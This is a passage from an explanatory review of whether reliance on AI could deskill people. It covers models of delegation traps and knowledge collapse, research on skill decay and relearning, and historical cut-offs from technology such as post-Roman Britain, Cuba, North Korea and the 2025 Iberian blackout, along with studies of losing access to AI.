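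A real society could recover more slowly than the one in the model. The equation assumes that people learn at the same underlying rate even after the teachers have died and the tools have rusted, and that nobody starves in the meantime. It also reduces everything a civilization can do to one number. Even so, the claim that recovery would take centuries needs support from outside the model.

The equations better support the idea that people would not stop delegating in the first place. Once their capability is close to zero, almost any AI does better work than they do. Social pressure keeps the simulated people delegating even if K falls to zero, because that part of the equation does not depend on how good the AI is. They recover only if somebody stops the delegation from outside.

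### A learner with two possible futures

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model one learner who faces many similar tasks. The learner's skill is θ, the AI's skill is θa, and p is the share of tasks the learner delegates:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θa)²]

As in the model by Park and colleagues, practice raises skill and delegation lowers it. Δ sets how quickly unpractised skill decays. In the second equation, (1 − θ)² measures how badly the learner does the task, and (1 − θa)² measures how badly the AI does it. The learner delegates more whenever the AI does better than the learner, and κ sets how quickly this habit changes.

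If a teacher or employer fixes p, the share of tasks delegated, the trap disappears, because skill always settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With Δ = 2, for example, people who delegate 20 per cent of their tasks end up with a skill of 0.67, whether they began as novices or experts. Two stable outcomes appear only when learners adjust their delegation to the results they see. They then end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and complete delegation.

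The boundary between the two basins runs through a saddle, a balance point like the top of a mountain pass. There, the learner is exactly as skilled as the AI, and the share of delegated tasks is:

p = (1 − θa) / (1 − (1 − Δ)θa)

With Δ = 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, a learner who matches the AI's skill will slide into dependence if they start by delegating more than 33 per cent of their tasks. If the AI's skill is 0.8, this threshold falls to 11 per cent. Weaker learners cannot safely delegate more than this, and most must delegate less. Huang and Vishnoi prove that better AI never shrinks the range of starting conditions that lead to dependence.

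In one mathematical model, a learner who is weaker than the AI will provably end up doing worse with it than without it, even if the AI helps at first. In simulations, the period of apparent benefit can grow sharply as the AI improves. People who cut back on using AI only once their results get worse may therefore take longer to do so when the AI is better.

Here too, skill returns once delegation stops. With p = 0, the first equation becomes dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)², so a learner with any skill left recovers towards full skill. With Δ = 2, complete delegation takes about 52 units of time to reduce a learner's skill from 0.8 to 0.01, and practice without AI restores it to 0.8 in about 10. A learner would be stuck only at a skill of exactly zero, which no one who starts above zero reaches in a finite time. Every child starts close to zero and still learns, so this exception has little relevance to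 real people.

Huang and Vishnoi present their model as a qualitative description and did not calibrate it to real behaviour, but they tried several variations. In one, learners pick up some skill by studying the AI's answers. Dependent learners then keep part of their skill, but the trap remains.

### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the general knowledge that a community shares and has to produce for itself. Doctors, for example, need general knowledge about diseases as well as details about each patient. When they work through a difficult case, they mainly help their own patient, but they also add a little to what all doctors know. If an AI system gives them good advice about the patient, they have less reason to make that effort, and the community loses what it would have learned.

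The stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one period to the next as follows:

next X = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X + λIe)]

Here e is the effort each person puts into learning, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much their effort adds to the stock, and σ² measures how quickly the world changes. For example, doctors who stopped learning would gradually fall behind as new diseases and treatments appeared.

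Acemoglu and colleagues call the worst outcome "knowledge collapse". In their model, knowledge disappears because it goes out of date, not because people forget it. That fits medicine or finance better than an old power grid, whose physics will be the same in sixty years. The model also assumes that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge, so even very accurate AI is useless after the collapse.

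The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people's effort responds to its rewards. An elasticity of 4 means that when the reward for learning falls by 1 per cent, people put in about 4 per cent less effort. If the elasticity is below 4, any amount of knowledge, however small, eventually grows to a single stable level. More accurate AI lowers that level but does not create a trap.

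If the elasticity is above 4, zero knowledge is also a stable outcome. A community then needs a minimum stock of knowledge to avoid collapse, and more accurate AI raises the minimum. Above a certain accuracy, every community collapses, no matter how much it knew at the start.

In this high-elasticity case, unlike in the other models, the loss of knowledge could outlast AI, because zero knowledge remains stable even without AI. Once a community has lost enough shared knowledge, people have too little general knowledge to benefit from studying their own problems, so nobody makes the effort that would rebuild it. Removing AI would help some communities by lowering the minimum knowledge a community needs to recover, but those below the new minimum would not recover.

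MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a remedy in which governments would ban AI systems that give personal recommendations until people had rebuilt enough knowledge, and then permanently limit how accurate those systems could be. In the high-elasticity case, the ban would work only if it came early enough.

No one knows whether any real community is in that position. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate the elasticity of effort, although their result depends on it. Acemoglu and colleagues do suggest that compulsory training makes effort less elastic in professions such as medicine.

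Human history is some evidence against a high elasticity of effort. If the elasticity had always been above 4, people who began with almost no general knowledge could not have accumulated any, but early humans did. Either their effort was less elastic, perhaps because they were hungry, or something outside the model raised their knowledge above the minimum.

The model also leaves out people who might prevent a complete collapse. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in a generation is identical in the model and that generations never overlap, and argues that the results would change if generations did overlap. The equation supports part of this objection. If even a few people in each generation kept learning regardless of the reward, λIe would never reach zero, and neither would the stock of knowledge, though it might still settle at a very low level.

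Kallel and El Louadi also question the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to let AI produce some, the worst outcome is a small stock of knowledge rather than none.

There is some evidence that people have begun to share less knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite research on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But programmers may have moved these discussions to private chats and company websites, in which case they still have the knowledge but share it less widely.

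### Giving up on checking

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models the choice of whether to check an AI system's work before using it as a prisoner's dilemma. In this model, each person does better by skipping the checks to save time, although everyone would be better off if all of them checked. When most people skip the checks, careful users fall behind and give up checking too, an outcome Hila calls "delegation lock-in".

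Hila expects this lock-in to be stable only for a time. As unnoticed errors accumulate, the AI's output becomes less useful, and people have a reason to start checking again. By then, however, delegation may have weakened their ability to judge that output. Other outcomes are possible. For example, a minority of users might never stop checking, or institutions might require everyone to check. Hila's argument is conceptual and not fitted to data.

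### A trap while AI is available

The models support the idea that, while AI remains available, people who act on immediate results can slide into dependence and stay there. Better AI can make this more likely. Huang and Vishnoi's result for fixed delegation suggests a way out, because a rule that held delegation at a moderate level would remove the second stable state. Such a rule would have to withstand competitive pressure to use more AI.

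The models give much less support to the idea that the loss would outlast AI. People recover after delegation stops in the models of Park and colleagues and of Huang and Vishnoi. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, they fail to recover only if their effort is extremely elastic. A stronger case for permanence would have to rest on factors these models omit, such as a shortage of teachers, tools or food while people are trying to relearn.

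## Could lost abilities be relearned quickly?

How fast a lost ability comes back depends on who still has it. A person may regain a skill they once had, a group may learn from outsiders who still practise it, or a society may have to rebuild a skill that nobody alive has ever had. After full enfeeblement, rebuilding would be the only option, because everyone who once had the skill would be dead and there would be no outsiders to learn from. The two easier cases still matter because a society would pass through them before that point, while its last experts were retired but alive or a few other countries still had experts.

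### People who once had the skill

In experiments published in 1885, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured relearning by memorizing rows of 13 nonsense syllables, waiting, and then learning the same rows again. His measure, "savings", is the share of the original learning time that he no longer needed. If a row takes 25 repetitions at first and 20 the second time, the savings are 20 per cent.

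In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment with Dros as the only subject. He spent about 70 hours learning and relearning lists. When relearning a list after 20 minutes, Ebbinghaus saved 58 per cent of the original learning time and Dros saved 47 per cent. After a day, both saved about a third. After 31 days, Ebbinghaus saved 21 per cent, but Dros saved only 4 per cent. Dros had learned his 31-day lists early in the experiment, when he was learning faster, and correcting for this raises his figure to about 14 per cent. Two people in an earlier German replication saved 20 and 26 per cent.

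Savings of 20 per cent are modest, since relearning still takes four-fifths of the original time. But nonsense syllables are especially hard to remember, because learners have nothing to connect them to. People keep meaningful knowledge much longer. In 1984, the American psychologist Harry Bahrick reported tests on more than 700 people who had studied Spanish at school, some of them 50 years earlier. They had forgotten a lot in the first few years, but what remained stayed fairly stable for decades. A retired engineer may similarly remember enough to be useful long after leaving the job.

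*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles on the loss of practical skills. It measured this loss in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores vary. A change of −1 means that the average person now scores below about five in six newly trained people.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change in performance |
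|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

The losses are large, but they don't grow steadily with time. People cannot be better at a task after two months without practice than after one week, so the differences must come partly from the tasks that researchers chose. Most of the results came from laboratories, and only three covered more than a year. For those three, the abstract gives −1.4 instead of −1.27. At −1.4, about 92 per cent of newly trained people would outperform the average person who had gone a year without practice. Arthur and colleagues seem to have misread this percentage as a level of performance, since they write that the average participant performed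 at less than 92 per cent of their earlier level.

Physical skills declined less than mental ones (an average change of −0.75, compared with −1.15). This makes enfeeblement more worrying, because diagnosing faults and planning repairs are mostly mental work.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a larger analysis of 457 reports on skills that involve movement, found that people who stopped practising lost half their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. Decay was milder in workplaces, where *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* reports an average change of only −0.38 and no clear linear relationship with the length of the break.

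These meta-analyses measure how well people perform after a break, not how long they take to recover, as Ebbinghaus did. A surgeon who has not operated for two years might do badly on the first morning and be nearly as good as before within a month, but the meta-analyses would measure the first morning. They therefore probably overstate the loss for a society with time to practise. But this kind of recovery is possible only while people who once had the skill are alive.

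### Groups that can learn from others

The United States Navy's return to celestial navigation shows that an organization can restart teaching long before it restores the skill. Like the Naval Academy, the Navy's officer training programme at civilian universities dropped the subject, and Arneson's *USN Cites Modern Threats to (again) Start Teaching Celestial Navigation* (2015) dates that decision to 2000. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that the fleet ended all its training in celestial navigation in 2006. Ships' navigators began to learn it again in 2011, four years before the Academy's students did, according to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*.

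The Naval Academy's new course in celestial navigation lasts three hours (Laursen, 2015, *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant*). One person familiar with the classes guesses that learning to use a sextant in the field could take a year (HeraldNet, *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*). The Navy's school for ships' officers in Newport gives 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice, according to Ocean Navigator. If a government kept a register of essential skills and recorded only whether each one was taught, it would count the three-hour course as a full recovery.

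American shipyards in the Second World War trained far more people, and much faster. They built thousands of Liberty ships, which were standard cargo vessels, and many of their workers had never worked in a shipyard before. Time reported during the Second World War that West Coast yards had averaged 309 days from laying the keel to delivery in the First. According to a course page from the University of Houston, the first Liberty ships at each yard took more than six months, but by late 1943 a ship took 30 days, and labour productivity rose by about 40 per cent a year. The industrialist Henry Kaiser set up schools at his yards to teach unskilled labourers and replaced riveting with welding, according to Maritime Reporter (2014). As a publicity stunt, one of his yards built a ship in under five days and fitted it out in three more.

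These times leave out the work that yards did before laying the keel. Naval Gazing (2021) estimates that a ship took about 85 days in 1943, including 35 days to make the parts. The economist Peter Thompson found in 2001 that much of the improvement came from additional equipment rather than from workers' learning.

The trainees also joined an industry where others already knew how to build ships. British shipbuilders had supplied the basic design, American mills could make the steel, and experienced managers could divide the work into jobs small enough for a newcomer to learn quickly. If all the naval architects and steelmakers had died, Kaiser's schools would have had nothing to teach. Cuban farmers who went back to ploughing with oxen in the 1990s likewise had older people to learn from.

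The Inughuit of northwestern Greenland had no such teachers for several generations. When a British expedition reached them in 1818, they had no kayaks, bows or fish spears, although their ancestors had used them. LeMoine, Kaplan and Darwent think the loss was probably related to a massive epidemic (*Living on the Edge*, 2016). *Introducing the North Water*, a history of the region, cites counts of 140 people in the 1850s and about 100 in the early 1860s. Without kayaks they could hunt only from the ice, so each spring they had to catch enough animals to last the summer. They largely left reindeer and salmon alone because they had no suitable weapons.

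Around 1863, a small group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island in what is now Canada. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Qitdlarssuaq*, about 50 people had set out under a shaman of that name and about half turned back, though accounts conflict. One of the migrants later told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that they had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks, shoot with bows and spear salmon. The migrants adopted the Inughuit sledge, which was better than their own. A century later, LeMoine and colleagues note, some 38 per cent of the population could trace part of their ancestry to the newcomers.

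No one recorded how long the Inughuit took to master each tool, but they did so within about 40 years of the migrants' arrival, because Rasmussen heard the story in 1903. Before the migrants came, hunger had not been enough to make them reinvent the kayak. They may have been without kayaks for only a fairly short time. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2017) describes a kayak found farther north with surprisingly recent antler pieces.

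An epidemic is less likely to kill everyone with a particular skill in a modern country than in a community of 100 people, because the country is far larger. But for some specialized industrial processes, the number of people with the skill may also be about 100. The Inughuit recovered because their neighbours still had the skills they had lost. The Amish might similarly be able to teach others to farm, but not to run a national power grid.

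### Societies with nobody left to ask

In the 2000s, American nuclear weapons engineers had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some warheads, about a decade after production had ended. Their predecessors had kept few records, and most of the experienced staff had left. Rebuilding the process took years, and at first the new material did not behave like the old. The engineers eventually discovered that the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed and that modern purification removed. The people who first made Fogbank had not known they needed the impurity, so even complete records of what they knew would have left this out.

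The Fogbank engineers had the rest of American industry to help them. Researchers who study civilizational collapse have considered what people could do without that help. In a 2020 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez judged that a collapse was unlikely to lead directly to human extinction, even if it killed the great majority of people. One reason was that survivors could live on stored food and salvaged goods while they learned to produce their own. She did not estimate how likely they would be to regain modern technology. Haydn Belfield's 2023 book chapter, *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*, also treats survival and recovery as separate questions.

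Optimism about such collapses does not carry over directly to enfeeblement. A catastrophe that kills most people leaves plenty of food and equipment for each survivor. In *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding civilization, the British scientist Lewis Dartnell calculates that one supermarket could feed a single person for about 55 years. The same supermarket would feed a town of 10,000 for two days. If an enfeebled society lost its machines, its whole population would still be alive and need food. It would also have fewer farmers and mechanics than today's population, from which Rodriguez's survivors come.

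Much of Dartnell's book concerns which steps depend on earlier ones. Charcoal burns hot enough to smelt iron and to turn limestone into lime, which people need for mortar and many chemical processes. With iron they can build a lathe, a machine that shapes metal parts as they spin. A lathe can make most of the parts for a better lathe and for other machine tools, and with accurate machine tools people can build engines, turbines and generators. Someone who had a perfect description of a turbine but no way to cut metal accurately would have to complete several earlier steps first.

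Salvage lets people skip steps. Dartnell describes how residents of Goražde, a Bosnian town under siege in the 1990s, made electricity with improvised water wheels and scavenged generators. They did not have to mine copper or draw it into wire, although somebody had to know what a generator does. People can also aim for an older version of a technology. Power grids worked for decades before they had computer chips, so a society that could not make chips might still restore its electricity with mechanical switches and telephones.

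### Relearning before the supplies run out

To recover in time, people must relearn a task before their remaining supplies run out or their equipment breaks down without it. The mathematical models of skill loss give recovery times from a few years to several centuries, depending on their settings, but they do not include this deadline.

Electricity supply shows how the test works. Suppose that AI has run a country's grid for sixty years and then stops for good. The country has 1,000 large transformers in service and 60 spares. Three per cent of the working transformers fail each year, and essential services need at least 500. The spares cover the first two years of failures. After that, the number in service falls by 3 per cent a year and reaches 500 after another 23 years. The country therefore has about 25 years to learn to make transformers. If people need two years to collect the records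 and organize the work, five to train a first group, and eight to build a factory and correct their mistakes, they will finish in 15 years, about ten years before the deadline. But if 6 per cent of transformers fail each year, the country has only about 12 years, roughly three fewer than it needs.

Running the grid is a more urgent problem. Operators must balance supply and demand from second to second, so if AI systems took over this job and then stopped, most of the country would lose power within minutes. Hospitals and waterworks might have enough fuel for ten days of emergency power. The table adds one more task, and all its figures are illustrative assumptions.

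| Task | How long supplies last without it | Time to relearn it | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting and balancing the grid | 10 days | 1 year | No |
| Repairing lines and substations | 2 years | 1 year | Yes |
| Making transformers | 25 years | 15 years | Yes |

The two favourable results assume that somebody can keep the grid running. If nobody can, the trainees will have no power for their workshops and probably no clean water, and they may never get to use the 25 years. The country could avoid this by keeping a few hundred people in practice at restarting the grid. Relying on archives would be safer for transformer-making than for restarting the grid.

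A country that misses the deadline suffers a disaster, but the loss is permanent only if every later attempt to relearn also fails. Afterwards there would be fewer people and more salvage for each, so the survivors might be able to try again from an earlier step. Their chances would get worse in some ways as metal rusted and paper rotted. Dartnell has also pointed out that the first industrial revolution used up much of the coal that is easy to mine.

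### Could AI teach people?

AI systems that had run the grid for sixty years could be excellent teachers. They could answer questions, simulate rare faults and correct trainees as they worked. If people decided to relearn while AI was still running the grid, they would also have no deadline, because the AI would keep the power on in the meantime. Under these conditions, a country might regain most of its lost skills within about a generation.

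People would have to choose to relearn lost abilities, and a better teacher would not give them the incentive that Russell fears they would lack. AI would also be an unreliable teacher if AI itself were the problem. A system that had misjudged for years how fast its equipment was wearing out would teach its students the same mistake. They could catch some errors by experiment, for example by building a small grid and deliberately overloading it, but they would have to know there was something to test.

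If the AI systems were gone, people would need working archives or other AI models to relearn from. A solar-powered laptop can already run a modest language model offline. What survived would depend on the cause of the failure. A solar storm does most of its damage through long power lines and would probably spare most laptops, whereas a cyberattack might spread to them. Laptops also wear out, so if they lasted ten years and nobody could make new chips, people would have about that long to copy down what they needed.

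Written instructions might not be enough, whether they came from a book or an AI model. In the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded using published descriptions alone. The successful laboratories had all been in contact with people who had a working laser and could pass on details that nobody had thought to write down. AI systems that run factories might leave better records than those scientists did, because they could store every measurement and film every repair. Those records could still omit something important, as the Fogbank records did.

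While AI is still running, a government could test its records by giving novices the archive, an offline model and a disused substation, and timing how long they take to get it working. The result could replace the guess of one year for relearning to run a grid, and the novices' mistakes would show what the records left out.

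## What happened when societies were suddenly cut off from technology?

Several societies have lost technology they relied on, some over decades and two in about 90 seconds. Their histories show how people cope when supplies run out, which older skills they still have, and how much depends on neighbours who kept the technology.

### Britain after Rome

In the fourth century, people in lowland Britain bought many everyday goods from specialists. Large potteries sold tableware across whole regions, smiths made nails in bulk, and the Roman army and tax system kept money in circulation. The last large shipments of new coins arrived in about 402, much of the army left for Gaul in 407, and Roman rule ended around 410.

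In Roman Britain, towns, the money economy and the working state collapsed in the generations on either side of 400, according to a summary of the historian Robin Fleming's *The Material Fall of Roman Britain* (2021) in Boston College's *School Notes* (2021). People largely stopped smelting iron and copper, sawing planks, quarrying stone and tanning hides. They also no longer knew how to make wheel-thrown, kiln-fired pottery or build in stone.

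These losses affected ordinary people. A review in the London Review of Books of an earlier book by Fleming describes how hobnailed boots disappeared and families buried their dead without coffins, because they had no nails. Teeth got worse as people without pots ate food full of grit from open hearths. At Cadbury in Somerset, people dug up cremation urns from 200-year-old cemeteries and cooked in them.

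The potters probably lost their customers before they forgot their craft. A kiln that fires a thousand bowls is worth building only if carts can take the bowls to market and buyers have coins. Once that trade ended, a skilled potter had little reason to build such a kiln, and her children never saw it done. The crafts also relied on one another, since carpenters needed nails and quarrymen needed iron tools.

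The historian and archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins argued in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that Roman prosperity had made people vulnerable. Because they could buy good pots cheaply from far away, they no longer kept up the local skills of their ancestors. When the trade stopped, Britain sank below the economic level it had reached before the Romans came. Potters in southern Britain had used the wheel before the conquest, but the wheel then disappeared from most of the island for about three centuries. If Ward-Perkins is right, this is the closest historical parallel to enfeeblement, because an efficient system had led people to lose the skills they needed when it failed.

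Recovery was slow even though people a short voyage away still had the lost skills. Nobody in Britain minted coins again for about two centuries. Missionaries from Rome brought back building in stone around 600. In the 670s, the abbot Benedict Biscop fetched masons from Gaul to build a monastery at Monkwearmouth, in north-east England. He then sent for glassmakers because, according to the monk Bede, nobody in Britain knew their craft. The glassmakers taught it to the English. Masons had been working in Gaul all along, but Britain didn't benefit from their skills until someone there wanted a stone church and could pay for it.

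Other scholars see more adaptation than collapse. Most households in Roman Britain could never afford stone buildings. Wooden bowls and leather bags rot, so archaeologists may underestimate what people used instead of pottery. Peterborough Archaeology's discussion of Fleming's book points to places where settlement and traditions continued from the late Iron Age into the early Middle Ages. In 2025, Christopher Loveluck and colleagues reported in *Antiquity* that pollution from metalworking at Aldborough in Yorkshire continued through the fifth century and fell sharply only in the sixth. Skeletons from early medieval England are on average slightly taller than Romano-British ones, although migration from the Continent may explain that.

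Nobody counted the dead, and estimates of how far the population fell vary widely. The evidence that people lost skills is strong for wheel-made pottery and mortared building, but weaker for metalworking. It holds whether or not the average farmer was worse off. A farmer who no longer paid Roman taxes may have eaten better than his grandfather but been unable to find anyone who could build a bathhouse.

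### Cuba and North Korea in the 1990s

Cuba and North Korea both farmed with tractors, chemical fertilizer and powered irrigation, and both relied on the Soviet bloc for oil and other supplies on favourable terms. The bloc's collapse ended this trade within about two years.

Cuba's foreign trade fell by 80 per cent, according to *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*, a study of allergic disease in the country. Cuba had imported about half of its food, and the food energy available per person fell by 40 per cent. *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans* cites surveys in two cities in which daily intake fell by more than a third, from 2,899 kilocalories in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993.

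Cuban farmers more than doubled the number of working oxen during the 1990s, and city residents planted vegetables on empty lots. Ox teams came back into use quickly because older farmers still knew how to train and drive them. Cubans also took up cycling, but they relied on more than a million bicycles that the government had bought from China.

The epidemiologist Manuel Franco and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* in 2013 that Cuban adults lost an average of 5.5 kilograms between 1991 and 1995, as they ate less and walked and cycled more. Deaths from diabetes and heart disease later fell, and diabetes became more common again once people had regained the weight. The crisis also made many people ill, although some remember it as healthy because of this finding. About 50,000 Cubans developed a nerve disease linked to poor nutrition, which damaged many people's sight. Tuberculosis spread,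 more people died of infections, and more pregnant women and infants became anaemic. The economy began to improve in the mid-1990s but did not fully recover until after 2000.

North Korea suffered a famine after fuel shortages reduced fertilizer production and irrigation pumps lacked electricity. Harvests were already shrinking before floods destroyed crops and grain stores in 1995 and 1996. Estimates of the deaths range from about 240,000 to 3.5 million. In *Famine in North Korea* (2007), the political scientist Stephan Haggard and the economist Marcus Noland estimated that 600,000 to a million people died, or about 3 to 5 per cent of the population.

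Geography explains part of the difference. Cubans can grow food all year, whereas North Korea has long winters and little flat land, so it needed a lot of fertilizer to feed itself. Policy mattered too. In 1993 Cuba made it legal to hold dollars, which let relatives abroad send money, and in 1994 it allowed farmers to sell surplus food at market prices. North Korea restricted private trade and travel, which made it harder for hungry people to find food for themselves. Haggard and Noland argue that the government could have prevented the famine by importing more food or seeking help earlier. When foreign aid arrived, it fed up to a third of the population, but the government cut its own food purchases.

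With only two countries to compare, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. But a lack of farming knowledge is a poor explanation for the famine. North Korea had millions of people who knew how to grow rice and maize, but it lacked the fertilizer and fuel to grow enough. A country that trained people to work without AI could face the same problem if their methods produced too little for everyone.

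### Cuba's fuel shortage in 2026

Cuba is going through a second cut-off. In January 2026, after toppling Venezuela's leader, the United States stopped Venezuelan oil shipments to Cuba and threatened to sanction other suppliers. According to Gulf News' *Starved of fuel, Cubans scramble to make ends meet*, the Cuban government banned diesel sales and limited drivers to 20 litres of petrol, and they could wait months to get it. Reporter.gr's *Η κυβέρνηση της Κούβας ανακοίνωσε ότι ξέμεινε από πετρέλαιο* reports that by May the energy minister was saying the country had no diesel or fuel oil.

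People again returned to older methods. A taxi driver in Havana parked his car and went back to bricklaying, his former trade. Families cooked on charcoal, and donkeys carried some aid supplies. The Straits Times' *Tractors out, oxen in for fuel-starved Cuban farms* describes a farmer near Havana whose tractor, a government reward for high yields, sits in a shed while two oxen pull his plough. A litre of diesel costs about half the average monthly public-sector wage.

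The oxen have not restored the harvest. Farmers are planting less because they also lack fertilizer, seeds and power for their irrigation pumps. Cuba imports about 80 per cent of its food. One 52-year-old farm hand, who was a teenager when the Soviet Union collapsed, told reporters that the 1990s crisis was hard, "but nothing like this". Reporter.gr cites analysts who also think this crisis may be worse, partly because infrastructure has decayed and many young people have emigrated.

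Cubans now have some technology they lacked in the 1990s, but most of it comes from abroad. *How Cubans are navigating the US oil blockade* (López, 2026) describes rechargeable fans and solar-powered Chinese tricycles. Swissinfo's *Apagões, inflação e transporte limitado* reports that solar output in the first six weeks of the year was 42 per cent higher than in 2025. Total electricity supply still fell by 20 per cent, from a level that met only half of the country's needs.

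The 2026 shortage shows that an old skill, even if people keep it alive for decades, may not be enough to support the society that has grown up since. An AI-run country that kept a few thousand people who could farm by hand would face the same difficulty unless it also kept tools, seed and enough land for them to use.

### Twelve hours without a grid

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply in about 90 seconds. In a final report published by the association of Europe's grid operators, a 49-member panel blamed many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control and power stations that disconnected from the grid (ENTSO-E, 2026). News reports linked at least seven deaths to the blackout, including those of three family members in Galicia who were poisoned by a generator's exhaust fumes.

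Operators restored the grid in 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. They relied partly on "black start", in which a power station, often hydroelectric, starts without outside electricity and supplies a small area around it, called an island. Operators then join the islands, keeping supply and demand in balance as they grow. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight islands by 15:30, three hours after the collapse. The operators also imported power from France and Morocco, whose grids were still running.

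The Iberian restart went about as well as a restart can go. The operators had trained for it, their equipment was mostly intact, and neighbouring grids could help. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes that experts considered the recovery masterful for an outage of this size. Even so, some of the first black starts failed, and some lines repeatedly disconnected. Novices working from an archive would probably fail more often, while hospital generators ran low on fuel.

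Cuba's engineers have had far more practice at restarting a national grid. South China Morning Post's *More hardship in fuel-starved Cuba, hit by third nationwide blackout this year* (2026) reported three nationwide blackouts by early July, and The Rio Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026) reported eight by mid-October. The engineers can evidently restart the grid, but they cannot keep it running with old power stations and too little fuel.

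### When people lose access to AI

No country has yet been cut off from AI completely, but researchers have studied several partial cutoffs. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the ban lasted four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half for two working days and then recovered.

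That widely known finding is weak. Only about 2.4 per cent of those users released anything on a given day, and broader measures of their output showed no clear change. The two economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed more than 36,000 users and found no significant overall effect on output. Italians did close fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced programmers briefly did more work, and project owners accepted more of their changes, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving these programmers code with errors they could not recognize.

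*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, reached a different conclusion. It compared 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over four months and found that Italy's ChatGPT ban reduced productivity by 6.4 per cent and "skill acquisition" by 8.4 per cent. The second result would mean that ChatGPT had been helping people to learn. But the study measured skill by whether programmers used languages that were new to them. Someone can use a new language with ChatGPT's help without being able to write it alone, so the result doesn't show that AI prevents deskilling.

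Italy's ban on ChatGPT is also a mild test of dependence. ChatGPT was only four months old, so almost every programmer had learned to work without it. Other AI tools remained available, including GitHub's coding assistant, and searches for ways around the ban rose sharply.

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 three years later, when programmers relied on AI much more. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the American government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

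*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 GitHub users who had tried Fable 5 in those three days. During the suspension, the model's share of their proposed code changes fell from 82 per cent to under 1 per cent, and most of them switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They still proposed 5.0 changes a day, compared with 4.8 before the release. The share of proposals that became part of a project within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, a difference that could easily be chance.

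Hua's measure would miss many differences in quality, because in a sample of these proposals, programmers had approved 95 per cent of the accepted ones themselves. The study also compares one AI system with another, so it shows that people can replace a particular model overnight, but not how they would manage without one altogether.

Ordinary outages come closer to that. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a record of 5,868 service failures in 2025 and 2026 at 30 companies, including AI developers and providers of the cloud and software services that programmers use. At least one AI developer had an outage affecting programmers in about 14 per cent of the hours studied, counting only failures that lasted between one hour and a day. Wu then looked at people who write programs that trade cryptocurrency automatically and release them on Ethereum, a public ledger that records both new code and trades.

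On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders who released new code fell to about a third below normal. Two days later it was again down by a third, probably because the outage had interrupted work at an earlier stage. It appeared to rebound the day after that, though the rise could be chance. Over four days, releases were about 15 per cent below normal. Programs already running kept trading as usual.

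Wu's results show that these traders rely on AI to write code, but not that they have forgotten how to write it. Waiting makes sense if a service usually comes back within hours, so only a longer outage could distinguish people who choose to wait from people who have no alternative. Wu also cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months. They stayed faster during outages, apparently because using the assistant had improved their own skills.

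The longest planned withdrawal among these studies lasted two weeks. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely and spent more time with other people than those who gave it up for one day. But the researchers accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week. Anyone who could not do their job without AI would probably have refused, so the experiment provides little evidence about the most dependent users.

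### Who still had the knowledge

In almost all of these cases, somebody nearby remembered an older method, and somebody elsewhere still had the technology.

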